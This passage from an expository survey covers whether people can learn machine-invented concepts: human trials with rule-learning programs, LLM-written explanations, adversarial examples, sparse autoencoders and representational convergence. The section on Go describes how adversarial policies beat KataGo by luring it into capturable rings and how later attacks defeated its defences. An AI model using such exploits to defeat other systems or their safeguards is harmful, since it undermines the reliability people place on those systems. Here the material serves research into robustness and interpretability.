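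This was the first evidence that a program could meet Michie's ultra-strong standard, because people could use a rule that almost none of them could find on their own. But predicate invention doesn't seem to have contributed to the gain, since the program had four rules, the same number that "grandparent" needs without p1.

The students all understood the concept of a grandparent, but 21 of 22 people failed to recognise the same pattern in chemistry. Michie describes a similar difficulty with the illegal chess placements. People who saw only the coordinates found no meaningful pattern in several hours, while a professional data analyst worked out the complete rule in two days.

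### When an explanation makes people worse

In 2020, Ai and colleagues tested whether a program could teach people to play a game. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, because most adults already play the original well. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. Each winning set matches a line in noughts and crosses, but the layout hides the resemblance.

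The program's rules relied on the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make one pair so that your opponent has to block it, and choose it so that you can then win in two.

The researchers supplied the concept of a pair and explained it to every participant. The concept shortens the rule and reduces calculation, because a player can count pairs on the board instead of having to imagine each reply to a move and check that a winning move remains.

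From this, Ai and colleagues developed the cognitive window, which has two conditions. The first limits how much people must learn. They assume that a learner searches through possible sets of rules, much as their program does. If there are *m* templates, *p* basic predicates and at most *j* conditions in a rule, the number of possible sets of *n* rules is about

B = mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

With the four templates, two predicates and two conditions in this game, the limit B on the size of the space of possible explanations is 32ⁿ, where *n* is the largest number of rules that everyone in a given group can understand. An explanation from a larger space is expected to do harm.

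The second condition concerns the work of applying the rule, measured by the number of symbols a person must process. A board with nine places counts as 10, for instance, and finding one legal move counts as 34. If applying the explanation takes at least as much work as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game, the explanation should bring no benefit.

The main trial recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The analysis covered 58 with middling scores on an initial test, half of whom saw explanations in words and pictures during training. The other half saw only the correct moves. The results differed by type of question:

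| Question | Rules in the explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | 1 | No benefit, because the rule saves no work | No clear difference |
| Win in two | 2 | Benefit possible | Explained group did better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | 7 | Harm, because there is too much to learn | Explained group got worse (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the longest explanation and then applied that part wrongly. This would explain why it was worse than no explanation.

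The trial is better evidence of harm than of the window. Ai and colleagues estimated *n* from the written answers of people in the same experiment, then used these estimates to explain the harm. Participants rarely described more than two parts of the rule, or four in a small group of students. Any limit from two to six would have given the same prediction, and the experiment had only three types of question to test it. The lack of benefit for wins in one move also has a simpler explanation, since someone who can already see an unfinished line has little to learn.

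Results from other samples were less clear. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and the student version of the Island Game compared a group of seven people with a group of two. A stronger test would first fix *n* for a group of people, then predict which of several new explanations would help them.

### Learning to merge before learning to sort

If a seven-rule explanation is too much at once, it may help to teach part of it first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with people who had no programming background. Participants sorted objects by weight using only a balance that compares two at a time.

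Merge sort is an efficient sorting method that joins small ordered groups into larger ones. To merge two groups, a person or program compares the lightest remaining object in each, moves the lighter one to the end of a new row, and repeats this until one group is empty. The rest of the other group then goes on the end of the row. Once the person or program has "merge" as a single concept, the rule for sorting becomes much shorter, just as the rule for "grandparent" does once "parent" is available.

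People who learned merging before sorting became better at sorting than people who learned the tasks in the opposite order. Some worked out methods like merge sort on their own. People who had also seen explanations of the machine's rules adapted their strategies more successfully.

Ai and colleagues attribute the benefit of order to the fact that someone who can already merge has fewer possible rules to consider. That fits the first condition of the cognitive window, but practicing part of a task usually makes the whole easier anyway, so the trial supports the window only indirectly. It does suggest that an invented concept works better when taught in its own lesson than when included in a long explanation.

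### Explanations written by language models

In the chemistry trial, students read the program's rules directly. For the game and for sorting, researchers wrote templates by hand that put the rules into plain language. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that programs typically leave invented predicates unnamed, which can make long sets of rules hard to understand. Language models suggested suitable names in most of its tests, even without examples of the task, but a suitable name exists only if people already have the concept or something close to it.

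In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write whole explanations. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. Under the formula ID3 uses, a test that splits eight possible faults into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits.

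A program learned the strategy as five sets of rules, each with a new predicate. Some language models translated these into plain English, and others combined the translations into an explanation with intuitive names. Three models, including the two that had written the combined explanations, then scored the results. The researchers checked the top-scoring quarter by hand and rejected some explanations of one task for ignoring the structure of the circuit.

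Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 practised with feedback alone, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks.

The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, the experts' explanations led to better results on circuits than either practice alone or the models' explanations. The models' explanations were no better than practice alone. The researchers had not originally planned this comparison, and it involved fewer than 20 people per group on average, so it needs repeating.

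The clearest finding is that the language models acting as judges rated the generated explanations above the experts' handwritten templates, which had helped people in earlier trials. The judges seem to have given higher scores for detail and structure, while the templates kept to the main decision rule. The models in this trial included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may write better explanations. That would need to be tested with people, because a high score from another model did not predict learning here.

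### Readable chess tactics

Rules made from familiar concepts can also be too weak to be worth learning. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) took seven patterns that a logic-learning program from 1992 could learn, including forks, pins and skewers. They turned each into a rule that suggests up to three moves, and tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games.

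Krishnan and Martens judged each suggested move by how much worse it was than a chess engine's own choice. When the engine was Stockfish 14, all seven tactics did worse than random legal moves. The fork rule scored 676 and the random moves 328, where lower is better. When they used an earlier Maia network, set to roughly a beginner's level, five of the seven tactics beat random moves. They conclude that the tactics resemble a beginner's play.

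The error measure may make the tactics look worse than they are. It adds up the errors of all the suggested moves, giving later ones less weight, instead of averaging them. Three equally bad suggestions therefore get 2.13 times the error of one. If the random baseline suggested only one move per position, this alone could explain much of the gap. The tactics also apply only in some positions (forks apply in 32%), and a mistake may do more damage there.

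No people took part, so these results don't show whether the rules would help a learner. A player would know the vocabulary, since "fork" and "pin" are standard terms. The difficulty is that a fork is only sometimes a good move, and a rule that specified when would need many more conditions.

### From logic rules to neural networks

A reader who doesn't recognise p1 can replace it with "father or mother". A concept vector in AlphaZero comes with no such definition, only a list of weights and some positions that score highly. Researchers can write a definition, but the rules that Lin and colleagues wrote for Leela's features matched them only loosely. The trials also used exact rules and starting terms that people knew, such as "father" and "move", whereas a network's features are graded and depend on other features that may have no names either.

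As with "grandfather" and "great-grandparent", a new term should be worth learning if it shortens many explanations, or shortens one explanation in many places. The features that Lin and colleagues found behind two moves in the same position hardly overlapped, so a reader who learned the features for one move would have to learn an almost entirely new set for the other. Features that recur across many positions would be much better candidates for names.

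Explanations of neural networks probably also carry this risk of harm, since it depends more on the reader's memory than on where the rule came from. Anyone who explains a network to its users could check for harm as Ai and colleagues did, by comparing people who see the explanation with people who only practise.

None of these trials taught a concept from M−H, which Schut and colleagues tried to do with grandmasters. A trial could combine the two designs by giving some players AlphaZero's positions and moves alone, and others the same material plus a written definition of the concept. If the second group played better on new positions, that would be evidence that putting a machine's concept into words helps people learn it.

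## Is an unfamiliar concept knowledge, a flaw or an artefact of the method?

Putting one of AlphaZero's concepts into words would help players only if the concept is sound. A feature that nobody can name may be knowledge that people lack, a mistake the network makes, or a by-product of the method researchers used to find it. There is evidence for each possibility.

### Patterns in photographs that people cannot see

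An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network get it wrong. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a famous one, a photograph of a panda with changes too small for people to notice. A network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such changes add patterns that really help to tell one kind of object from another. Many researchers had assumed instead that the errors came from random quirks of the training images.

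They built a training set that looks wrong to any human reader:

1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a new label for it, such as "cat".
2. Adjust the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies the picture as a cat.
3. File the picture under "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do the same for every training picture, and train a new network on the result.
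5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the adjustments were meaningless, the new network should have learned almost nothing about real cats. These are the shares of ordinary test photographs that it classified correctly:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
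| Altered, with labels swapped by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

The bottom row is the best evidence, despite its lower scores. If the rule labels every dog a "cat", a dog's visible shape indicates the wrong label throughout training, so a network that relied on shape would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. With random labels, shape barely predicts the label, but the adjustments can introduce slight traces of visible features that add a little accuracy.

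In Ilyas and colleagues' definition of these patterns, a feature *f* gives each image a number, and the label *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if *y* · *f* is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an opponent makes the worst possible small change to each image. Suppose a feature is +1 for 80% of cats and −1 for the rest, and the reverse for dogs. With *y* = +1 for cats, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful. But if a small change can flip its value in any image, the worst-case average is −1, so the feature is not robust.

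The patterns also recur in different networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on pictures altered with the help of another network. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for that other network, as one would expect if they all pick up similar patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on these patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. For example, a picture that highlights the dog's ears leaves out part of what the network used.

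Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran made some from which a new network could not learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also does not isolate any single pattern that could count as a concept. Because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones, some of the patterns might reflect how people took or processed the pictures rather than the cats themselves.

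### By-products that still carry information

Buckner thinks the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out artefacts, which come from the way a system processes its input but can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the light came from, even though the flare was not part of the scene.

His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps, but it overshoots next to the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without getting rid of it. Someone can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but will get the wrong height if they use it to measure the signal. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found could also be useful for one purpose and misleading for another, and high accuracy on a test set would not reveal this.

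Unfamiliar features could also be real properties that people cannot perceive. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Buckner speculates that programs that predict how proteins fold may depend on patterns that people also cannot see, spread across the whole molecule. He concludes that scientists should not trust or dismiss such features until they know how the features arise.

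### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, researchers can compare an unfamiliar concept with the rules. Stones of one colour that connect along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with best play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could play only legal moves. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker is otherwise so weak that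 amateurs beat it.

The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, much too late to prevent it.

KataGo's internal concept of a living group matches the human one in almost all games but differs for large rings. A probe for "alive" could score extremely well on ordinary positions without exposing the difference. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network might count liberties by passing a running tally from stone to stone, a method that would work in more than 99.9% of games. On a large ring, the tally could go all the way round and count the same liberties again, making three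 liberties look like six.

Wang and colleagues found a possible sign of the problem by comparing two positions that differed only by a stone that broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of units in layer 26 differed sharply. Training KataGo on examples of the attack changed the same units in a similar way. These results suggest where to look for the faulty calculation, but they do not confirm Wu's explanation.

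### Defences that did not hold

KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against two later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. All the attacks in this table still rely on a ring:

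| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer in place of the usual network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo normally uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suspected that this design was to blame, but the transformer's failure counts against that. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, he gave another reason, which is that large rings are rare in self-play and what a program learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over to them well enough. The rings also vary enormously. To a person, the changes from one attack to the next are slight and hardly affect how difficult it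 is to defend, but each new attack can beat a program trained against the last.

Tseng and colleagues also found another mistake. In one shape, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. An attacker that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, though it did less well against deeper search. KataGo's input marks such forbidden moves, but Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from the many games in which the shape is harmless.

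The defences did make attacks harder. One fresh attacker won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of training at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Even so, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed KataGo's exploitability among the known imperfections of such programs. Wu, quoted by Scientific American, described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

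So a player who learned the status of groups from KataGo's evaluations would usually learn something true, and occasionally something false. The rules of Go settle whether an evaluation was correct, because the ring is captured. A strategic idea that improves a position slightly has no such decisive test.

### Chess from shuffled starting positions

Programs can also depend on familiar positions. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless, but the usual principles still apply. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays ordinary chess at an Elo rating of about 2750 without tree search. They report that its play drops "closer to amateur level" in Chess960, but they take this from earlier work and give no rating, so the size of the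 drop is unclear.

Lomasov and colleagues used probes to look for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are secure squares for a knight in enemy territory. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960 than on ordinary chess. One kind of probe's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, but only from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. They describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but their published figures show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6.

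They interpret the drop as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of understanding concepts. That may be partly true, but the test had only 40 Chess960 positions per concept. The ordinary positions also came from a different collection with its own labels, and this mismatch could account for some of the drop.

The more striking result is that probe accuracy fell across the network's 18 layers, from about 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to only 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues say that the later layers develop "alien" representations. Their evidence shows that these six concepts became harder to read, but it does not identify anything that replaced them. Some scores also fell in AlphaZero's later layers, which didn't prove that the network had lost the concepts. The early scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison with an untrained network, because the early layers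 are still close to a plain description of the board.

We therefore can't tell whether the later layers hold better chess ideas or habits that suit only ordinary openings. Switching off a late feature could help us find out. If this hurt play in both kinds of chess, the feature would probably be of general use. If it hurt only ordinary chess, the feature would more likely reflect memorised patterns.

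### Features that change with the tool

An unnamed feature in an image classifier or a Go program at least affects what the program does. The features that researchers extract with a sparse autoencoder may not even belong to the network in that sense. In a common version, the autoencoder tries to rebuild the network's activations *x* from a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … in amounts *c*₁, *c*₂, … that are never negative. It learns to minimise

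‖x − (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ · (c₁ + c₂ + …).

The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second keeps most of the amounts at zero, like the penalty on McGrath and colleagues' probes. Every direction has length 1. Other versions limit how many amounts can be nonzero at once.

The penalty can create entries that match no separate feature in the network. Suppose a network has two neurons, one for "red" and one for "round". A red square gives (1, 0), a blue ball gives (0, 1) and a red ball gives (1, 1). A dictionary with two entries can rebuild all three exactly, and the amounts for the red ball add up to 2. A third entry at (0.71, 0.71) could rebuild the red ball alone with an amount of 1.41. This smaller total lowers the penalty, so training favours a "red ball" entry, although the network computes only "red" and "round".

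Leask and colleagues found a similar result in language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Some entries in larger dictionaries held information that smaller ones had missed, but many others were combinations, such as an entry for Einstein that broke down into entries for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". No dictionary size gave a complete list of indivisible features.

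Results can also differ between dictionaries of the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values between runs. The runs shared just 30% of their features. Autoencoders trained with a penalty like the one above were more consistent than those that limited the number of active entries.

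Many dictionaries can rebuild the activations about equally well, and the starting values affect which one training produces. An entry that makes no sense to a chess player may therefore be an arbitrary mixture that another run would have divided differently. This could explain some of the puzzling features that Monroe and colleagues found in Maia-3. But a feature that appears in only one run may still be real, because the other run may have missed it.

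### Tests that separate the explanations

**Does changing the feature change behaviour?** Buckner recommends this test because changing a mere by-product should not change the thing it predicts. For example, flickering sunlight in one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura. The aura predicted that he was in the forest, but treating it would not have changed the trees. The test is less decisive in a network. Pushing the activations along the "red ball" direction would change both neurons and probably the output, even though the network has no "red ball" feature. Researchers should also check whether changing "red" and "round" separately has the same effect. A flaw also passes this test, since KataGo's error about rings affects its moves.

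**Does it hold on new data?** The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found held on new photographs of the same kind. KataGo's concept of a living group also held in almost every new game, until someone looked for exceptions. Positions from shuffled starts, or from games against an opponent trained to find mistakes, are therefore much more informative than additional positions from the usual source.

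A feature that recurs with different starting values and dictionary sizes is less likely to be an accident of one run. But an artefact can recur too, as the Gibbs overshoot does whenever a finite sum of waves approximates a sudden jump, so Buckner suggests using quite different methods on the same data. Flaws can also recur because programs with similar training make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs it had not been trained against. When Schut and colleagues filtered AlphaZero's concepts, they did not check whether a second training run would produce the same vectors.

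**Does teaching it help anyone?** If learners improve more than a comparison group that studied something else, that is direct evidence that the material contains something useful. It can still mislead if the program that supplied the material also scores the learners, because a pupil who copied KataGo's judgment of rings would get full marks from KataGo. Results from real games avoid this problem. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the attacker's games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He had learned a strategy that a machine found, although it works only against opponents with the same blind spot.

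## Could some machine concepts be impossible for people to understand?

The Go expert could learn the attacker's strategy because any player can see a ring of stones. Networks also contain features that nobody has managed to describe, and some researchers think that part of what machines know will always be beyond people. That is much stronger than saying people don't understand it now. There are three possibilities:

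- People may not understand a concept yet. The nim-sum was once unknown, but a schoolchild can now learn it.
- People may be able to understand a concept only with aids and plenty of time. Shapiro needed a computer and ten weeks to work out his rules for the pawn on a7.
- People may be unable to understand a concept however good the help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such concepts alien if they also matter to what the network computes.

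Researchers could not interpret some features in Maia-3, but this shows only that nobody understands them yet. Anyone who argues that there are machine concepts people could never understand has to explain why further work would fail.

### Memory and computing power

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will never completely understand some decisions of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

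1. A fully accurate explanation must include everything that affected the decision. If a network weighs 100 facts about a loan applicant, an explanation that mentions only two leaves out 98.
2. Some information can't be shortened without losing part of it, so some accurate explanations must be very long.
3. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine could hold a trillion.
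4. Simple types of computing machine can't solve certain problems that more powerful types can. Compared with a superintelligence, people are in practice like the simpler type.
5. People will therefore fail to understand some of its explanations.

No method can shorten every string of binary digits. There are 2ᴺ strings of length N but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so they can't all have their own shorter version. But this doesn't show that a machine's reasons can't be shortened. Even a long list can have a short description. Bouton's 651 triples, for instance, all follow from one rule.

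Yampolskiy's comparison with simpler machines is the weakest step in his argument. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can't always check that every opening bracket in a formula has a closing one, because it loses count when the brackets are nested deeply enough. The same machine could check brackets nested to any depth if it could keep a tally on paper. Likewise, a person with enough paper and time can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Yampolskiy makes his comparison with "unaugmented humans" and accepts that people would be in the same class as the machine "given infinite time". His argument therefore shows that people may need a great deal of help, not that help would be useless.

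People can also divide up the work. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a major result in algebra, and it fills thousands of journal pages. It is debatable whether anyone understands all of it, but the mathematicians could work on separate parts and rely on one another's results. Yampolskiy asks whether a person can completely understand a perfectly accurate explanation, and much of science and engineering would fail that test too.

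Yampolskiy also treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as their proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a program reaches each decision through a finite calculation, and repeating that calculation proves that the program makes that decision. Gödel's theorem could still rule out a proof that the decision was right, but it would limit a machine's proofs as well as a person's.

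### Carrying out a calculation and grasping it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the opposite view, which they call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people extra time, memory devices and well-designed explanations. The strong form could therefore be true even if Yampolskiy is right about people without aids.

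They offer this as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. The field needs at least the weak form to be true, which is a good reason to investigate the conjecture but isn't evidence for it.

They also leave the "explanatory complexity class" undefined. If the class contains only intelligences that people can understand, the principle is true by definition. If it contains every possible program, some will have no regularities for an explanation to use. For the weak form, they suggest measuring "most" by the share of variation an explanation accounts for, but an explanation of KataGo could score very well on that measure and still omit KataGo's mistake about rings.

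The conjecture draws on the physicist David Deutsch's idea, in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that people are universal explainers. Just as a universal computer can run any program given enough time and memory, some intelligences might be able to understand and explain any other intelligence in their class.

However, running a program only requires carrying out each step correctly. The language model Llama3-8B needs roughly one multiplication for each of its eight billion parameters to produce one word or part of a word. At one multiplication per second, a person would take about 250 years to get the right word, and she would still have no idea why the model produced it. Fazi writes of AlphaGo that "merely rendering the calculation" would hardly count as a meaningful form of understanding. Yampolskiy similarly argues that converting a network into a huge tree of "if" statements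 would give people something they could read but not understand.

To understand a long calculation, a person needs to divide it into parts she can understand, then combine them into larger ideas until she can hold the whole plan in mind. Shapiro and Kopec did this for the chess endgame with a pawn on a7. Bratko took a similar approach to the rook against knight endgame, but it had so many exceptions that it became hard to understand. The theory of universal computation guarantees that a person can follow the steps, but not that a suitable way to divide them exists, so the analogy leaves open whether some machine concepts are impossible for people to understand.

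### Concepts with no common measure

Fazi argues that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable. The word comes from Greek mathematics, where two lengths are incommensurable if no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The side and diagonal of a square are an example. In 1962, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the term to successive scientific theories that lack a shared vocabulary.

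Fazi gives the example of a handwritten zero. A person might recognise it as an upright oval, but a network learns from thousands of scans to detect complicated patterns of dark and light pixels. She thinks people could not have picked out these patterns themselves.

Calling a machine concept incommensurable with human concepts is a stronger claim than calling it unfamiliar. Maia-3's feature for an empty square beside a rook in the corner was unfamiliar, but a short phrase in ordinary chess language describes it. If a feature is incommensurable with human concepts, no such phrase is equivalent to it and no neutral vocabulary exists for comparing it with them, so naming the feature would not tell anyone what it meant.

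People might still learn to understand a machine concept that has no human equivalent. Fazi discusses Kuhn's distinction between translation and interpretation, under which people can come to understand a term even if their language has no equivalent. A foreigner can learn what the Korean word *jeong* means this way. Greek mathematicians couldn't express the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side in whole numbers, but they understood the two lengths well enough to prove that it was impossible.

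Fazi wants a more radical version of the idea than Kuhn's, because people and machines share no experience of the world. She ends by suggesting that there may be nothing to translate, because no human representation was ever possible, and leaves the question to future research.

Working on the same task may give people and machines enough in common for people to understand the machines' concepts, even without shared experience. People can describe king safety in AlphaZero, "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, and one network's trigonometric method of modular addition, although researchers may have found the easiest cases first.

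### Why different systems might share concepts

If capable systems tend to arrive at the same concepts, people may already have many of them. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost all of its effects from a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. If X is the exact state of the gas, Y is something far away, and f(X) is the short summary, then to a good approximation

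P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Someone who knows the summary gains almost nothing by learning the details. Wentworth proposes that most physical systems have summaries like this, that many kinds of learning system will find roughly the same ones, and that human concepts largely consist of them.

A learning system can miss a good summary, as Zhou and Riis's networks did when they failed to learn the nim-sum for seven heaps. This suggests that a summary can be short and useful but too hard for a particular learner to find. Nim is an artificial game, so the result doesn't refute a hypothesis about the physical world.

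In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying world. They argue that the more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer representations will work, so capable models have less room to differ.

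They tested this by comparing which inputs each model treats as similar. Suppose an image model places a photograph of a lighthouse nearest to photographs of a pier, a cliff and a harbour. A language model reads the captions and places the lighthouse nearest to the pier, the harbour and a church. The models agree on two of the three neighbours, so the lighthouse scores 0.67. The models' neighbour agreement is the average score over all inputs.

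Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar internal representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more like those of vision models when compared on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that full convergence may not be possible, because different senses may capture different information. Touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

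### What exactly is converging?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that larger models can appear to agree more just by chance. Some similarity scores rise when models have more activations for each input, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

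To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance would exceed only about 5% of the time. A score *s* with a maximum of 1 became

max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

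They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between language performance and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

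This may dismiss broader agreement too readily, since a correlation of 0.45 is still positive. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, also found that the correction alone can remove a trend when researchers choose the best match across layers. For one family of language models, it changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from each model's own features. When they instead compared fixed layers at the middle or end of the language models, the trend kept its direction after correction. They consider broader convergence an open question.

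How much models agree also depends on the scale of the comparison. Shi and colleagues discuss *Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues in which neighbour agreement collapsed on larger sets of inputs. Ten neighbours make up 1% of a set of 1,000 but only 0.01% of a set of 100,000, so matching them in the larger set requires agreement on much finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the set, agreement stayed fairly stable for some models. Models may therefore agree that harbours belong together but disagree about which harbours are most alike.

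*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that no one can judge the convergence claim until researchers specify what counts as the same representation. If any linear transformation is allowed, even unrelated models can easily match on a small sample. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 activations for each input, for example, a linear transformation can usually turn one model's activations exactly into the other's. But if all the distances between inputs' activations must be the same in both models, models with different designs will almost never match.

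Some of the similarity may also come from the networks' design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Shuffling the inputs probably wouldn't remove this effect, because even an untrained network tends to give similar texts similar activations. Network design is a less likely explanation for agreement between vision and language models, since one receives pixels and the other words.

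### Agreement with people

Even if different machines learn the same concept, people may not share it. Ilyas and colleagues found that different image classifiers pick up some of the same patterns that people can't see. Machines can also share a mistake, such as the weakness to ring attacks found in some Go programs.

As machines become more capable, their concepts could even become less like human ones. If strong models resemble one another and weak ones differ, superhuman chess programs might converge on concepts that no human player has reached. The agreement between vision and language models is weak evidence against this, because the language models learned from human writing and people also wrote the captions, while AlphaZero learned without such guidance.

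Huh and colleagues cite some direct evidence that networks agree with people. In some studies, networks' activations resembled brain activity, and in others, networks and people made similar judgments about which images were alike. These studies involve tasks people already do very well, such as vision.

People might not be able to explain even a representation that they share with a network. Yampolskiy points out that most people can't say how they recognise faces. If a network recognised faces the way the brain does, people still might not understand its method. The natural abstraction hypothesis is more encouraging because it concerns concepts that people use in thought and language.

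### What evidence would count

One success is enough to show that a particular concept isn't alien. Failure is much harder to interpret because a better teacher might still succeed. These observations would make each view more or less likely:

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some useful concepts are alien | People keep failing to learn a concept as teaching, tools and time improve, although other networks learn it from the same examples | People learn and explain the concepts that earlier groups could not |
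| Explanatory optimism | People can explain as much of the behaviour of stronger programs as of weaker ones | The share they can explain keeps shrinking despite better tools |
| Human and machine concepts are incommensurable | Descriptions in human terms keep missing when a feature is active, however much researchers refine them | Short descriptions predict the feature on new inputs, and changing the feature has the effect they imply |
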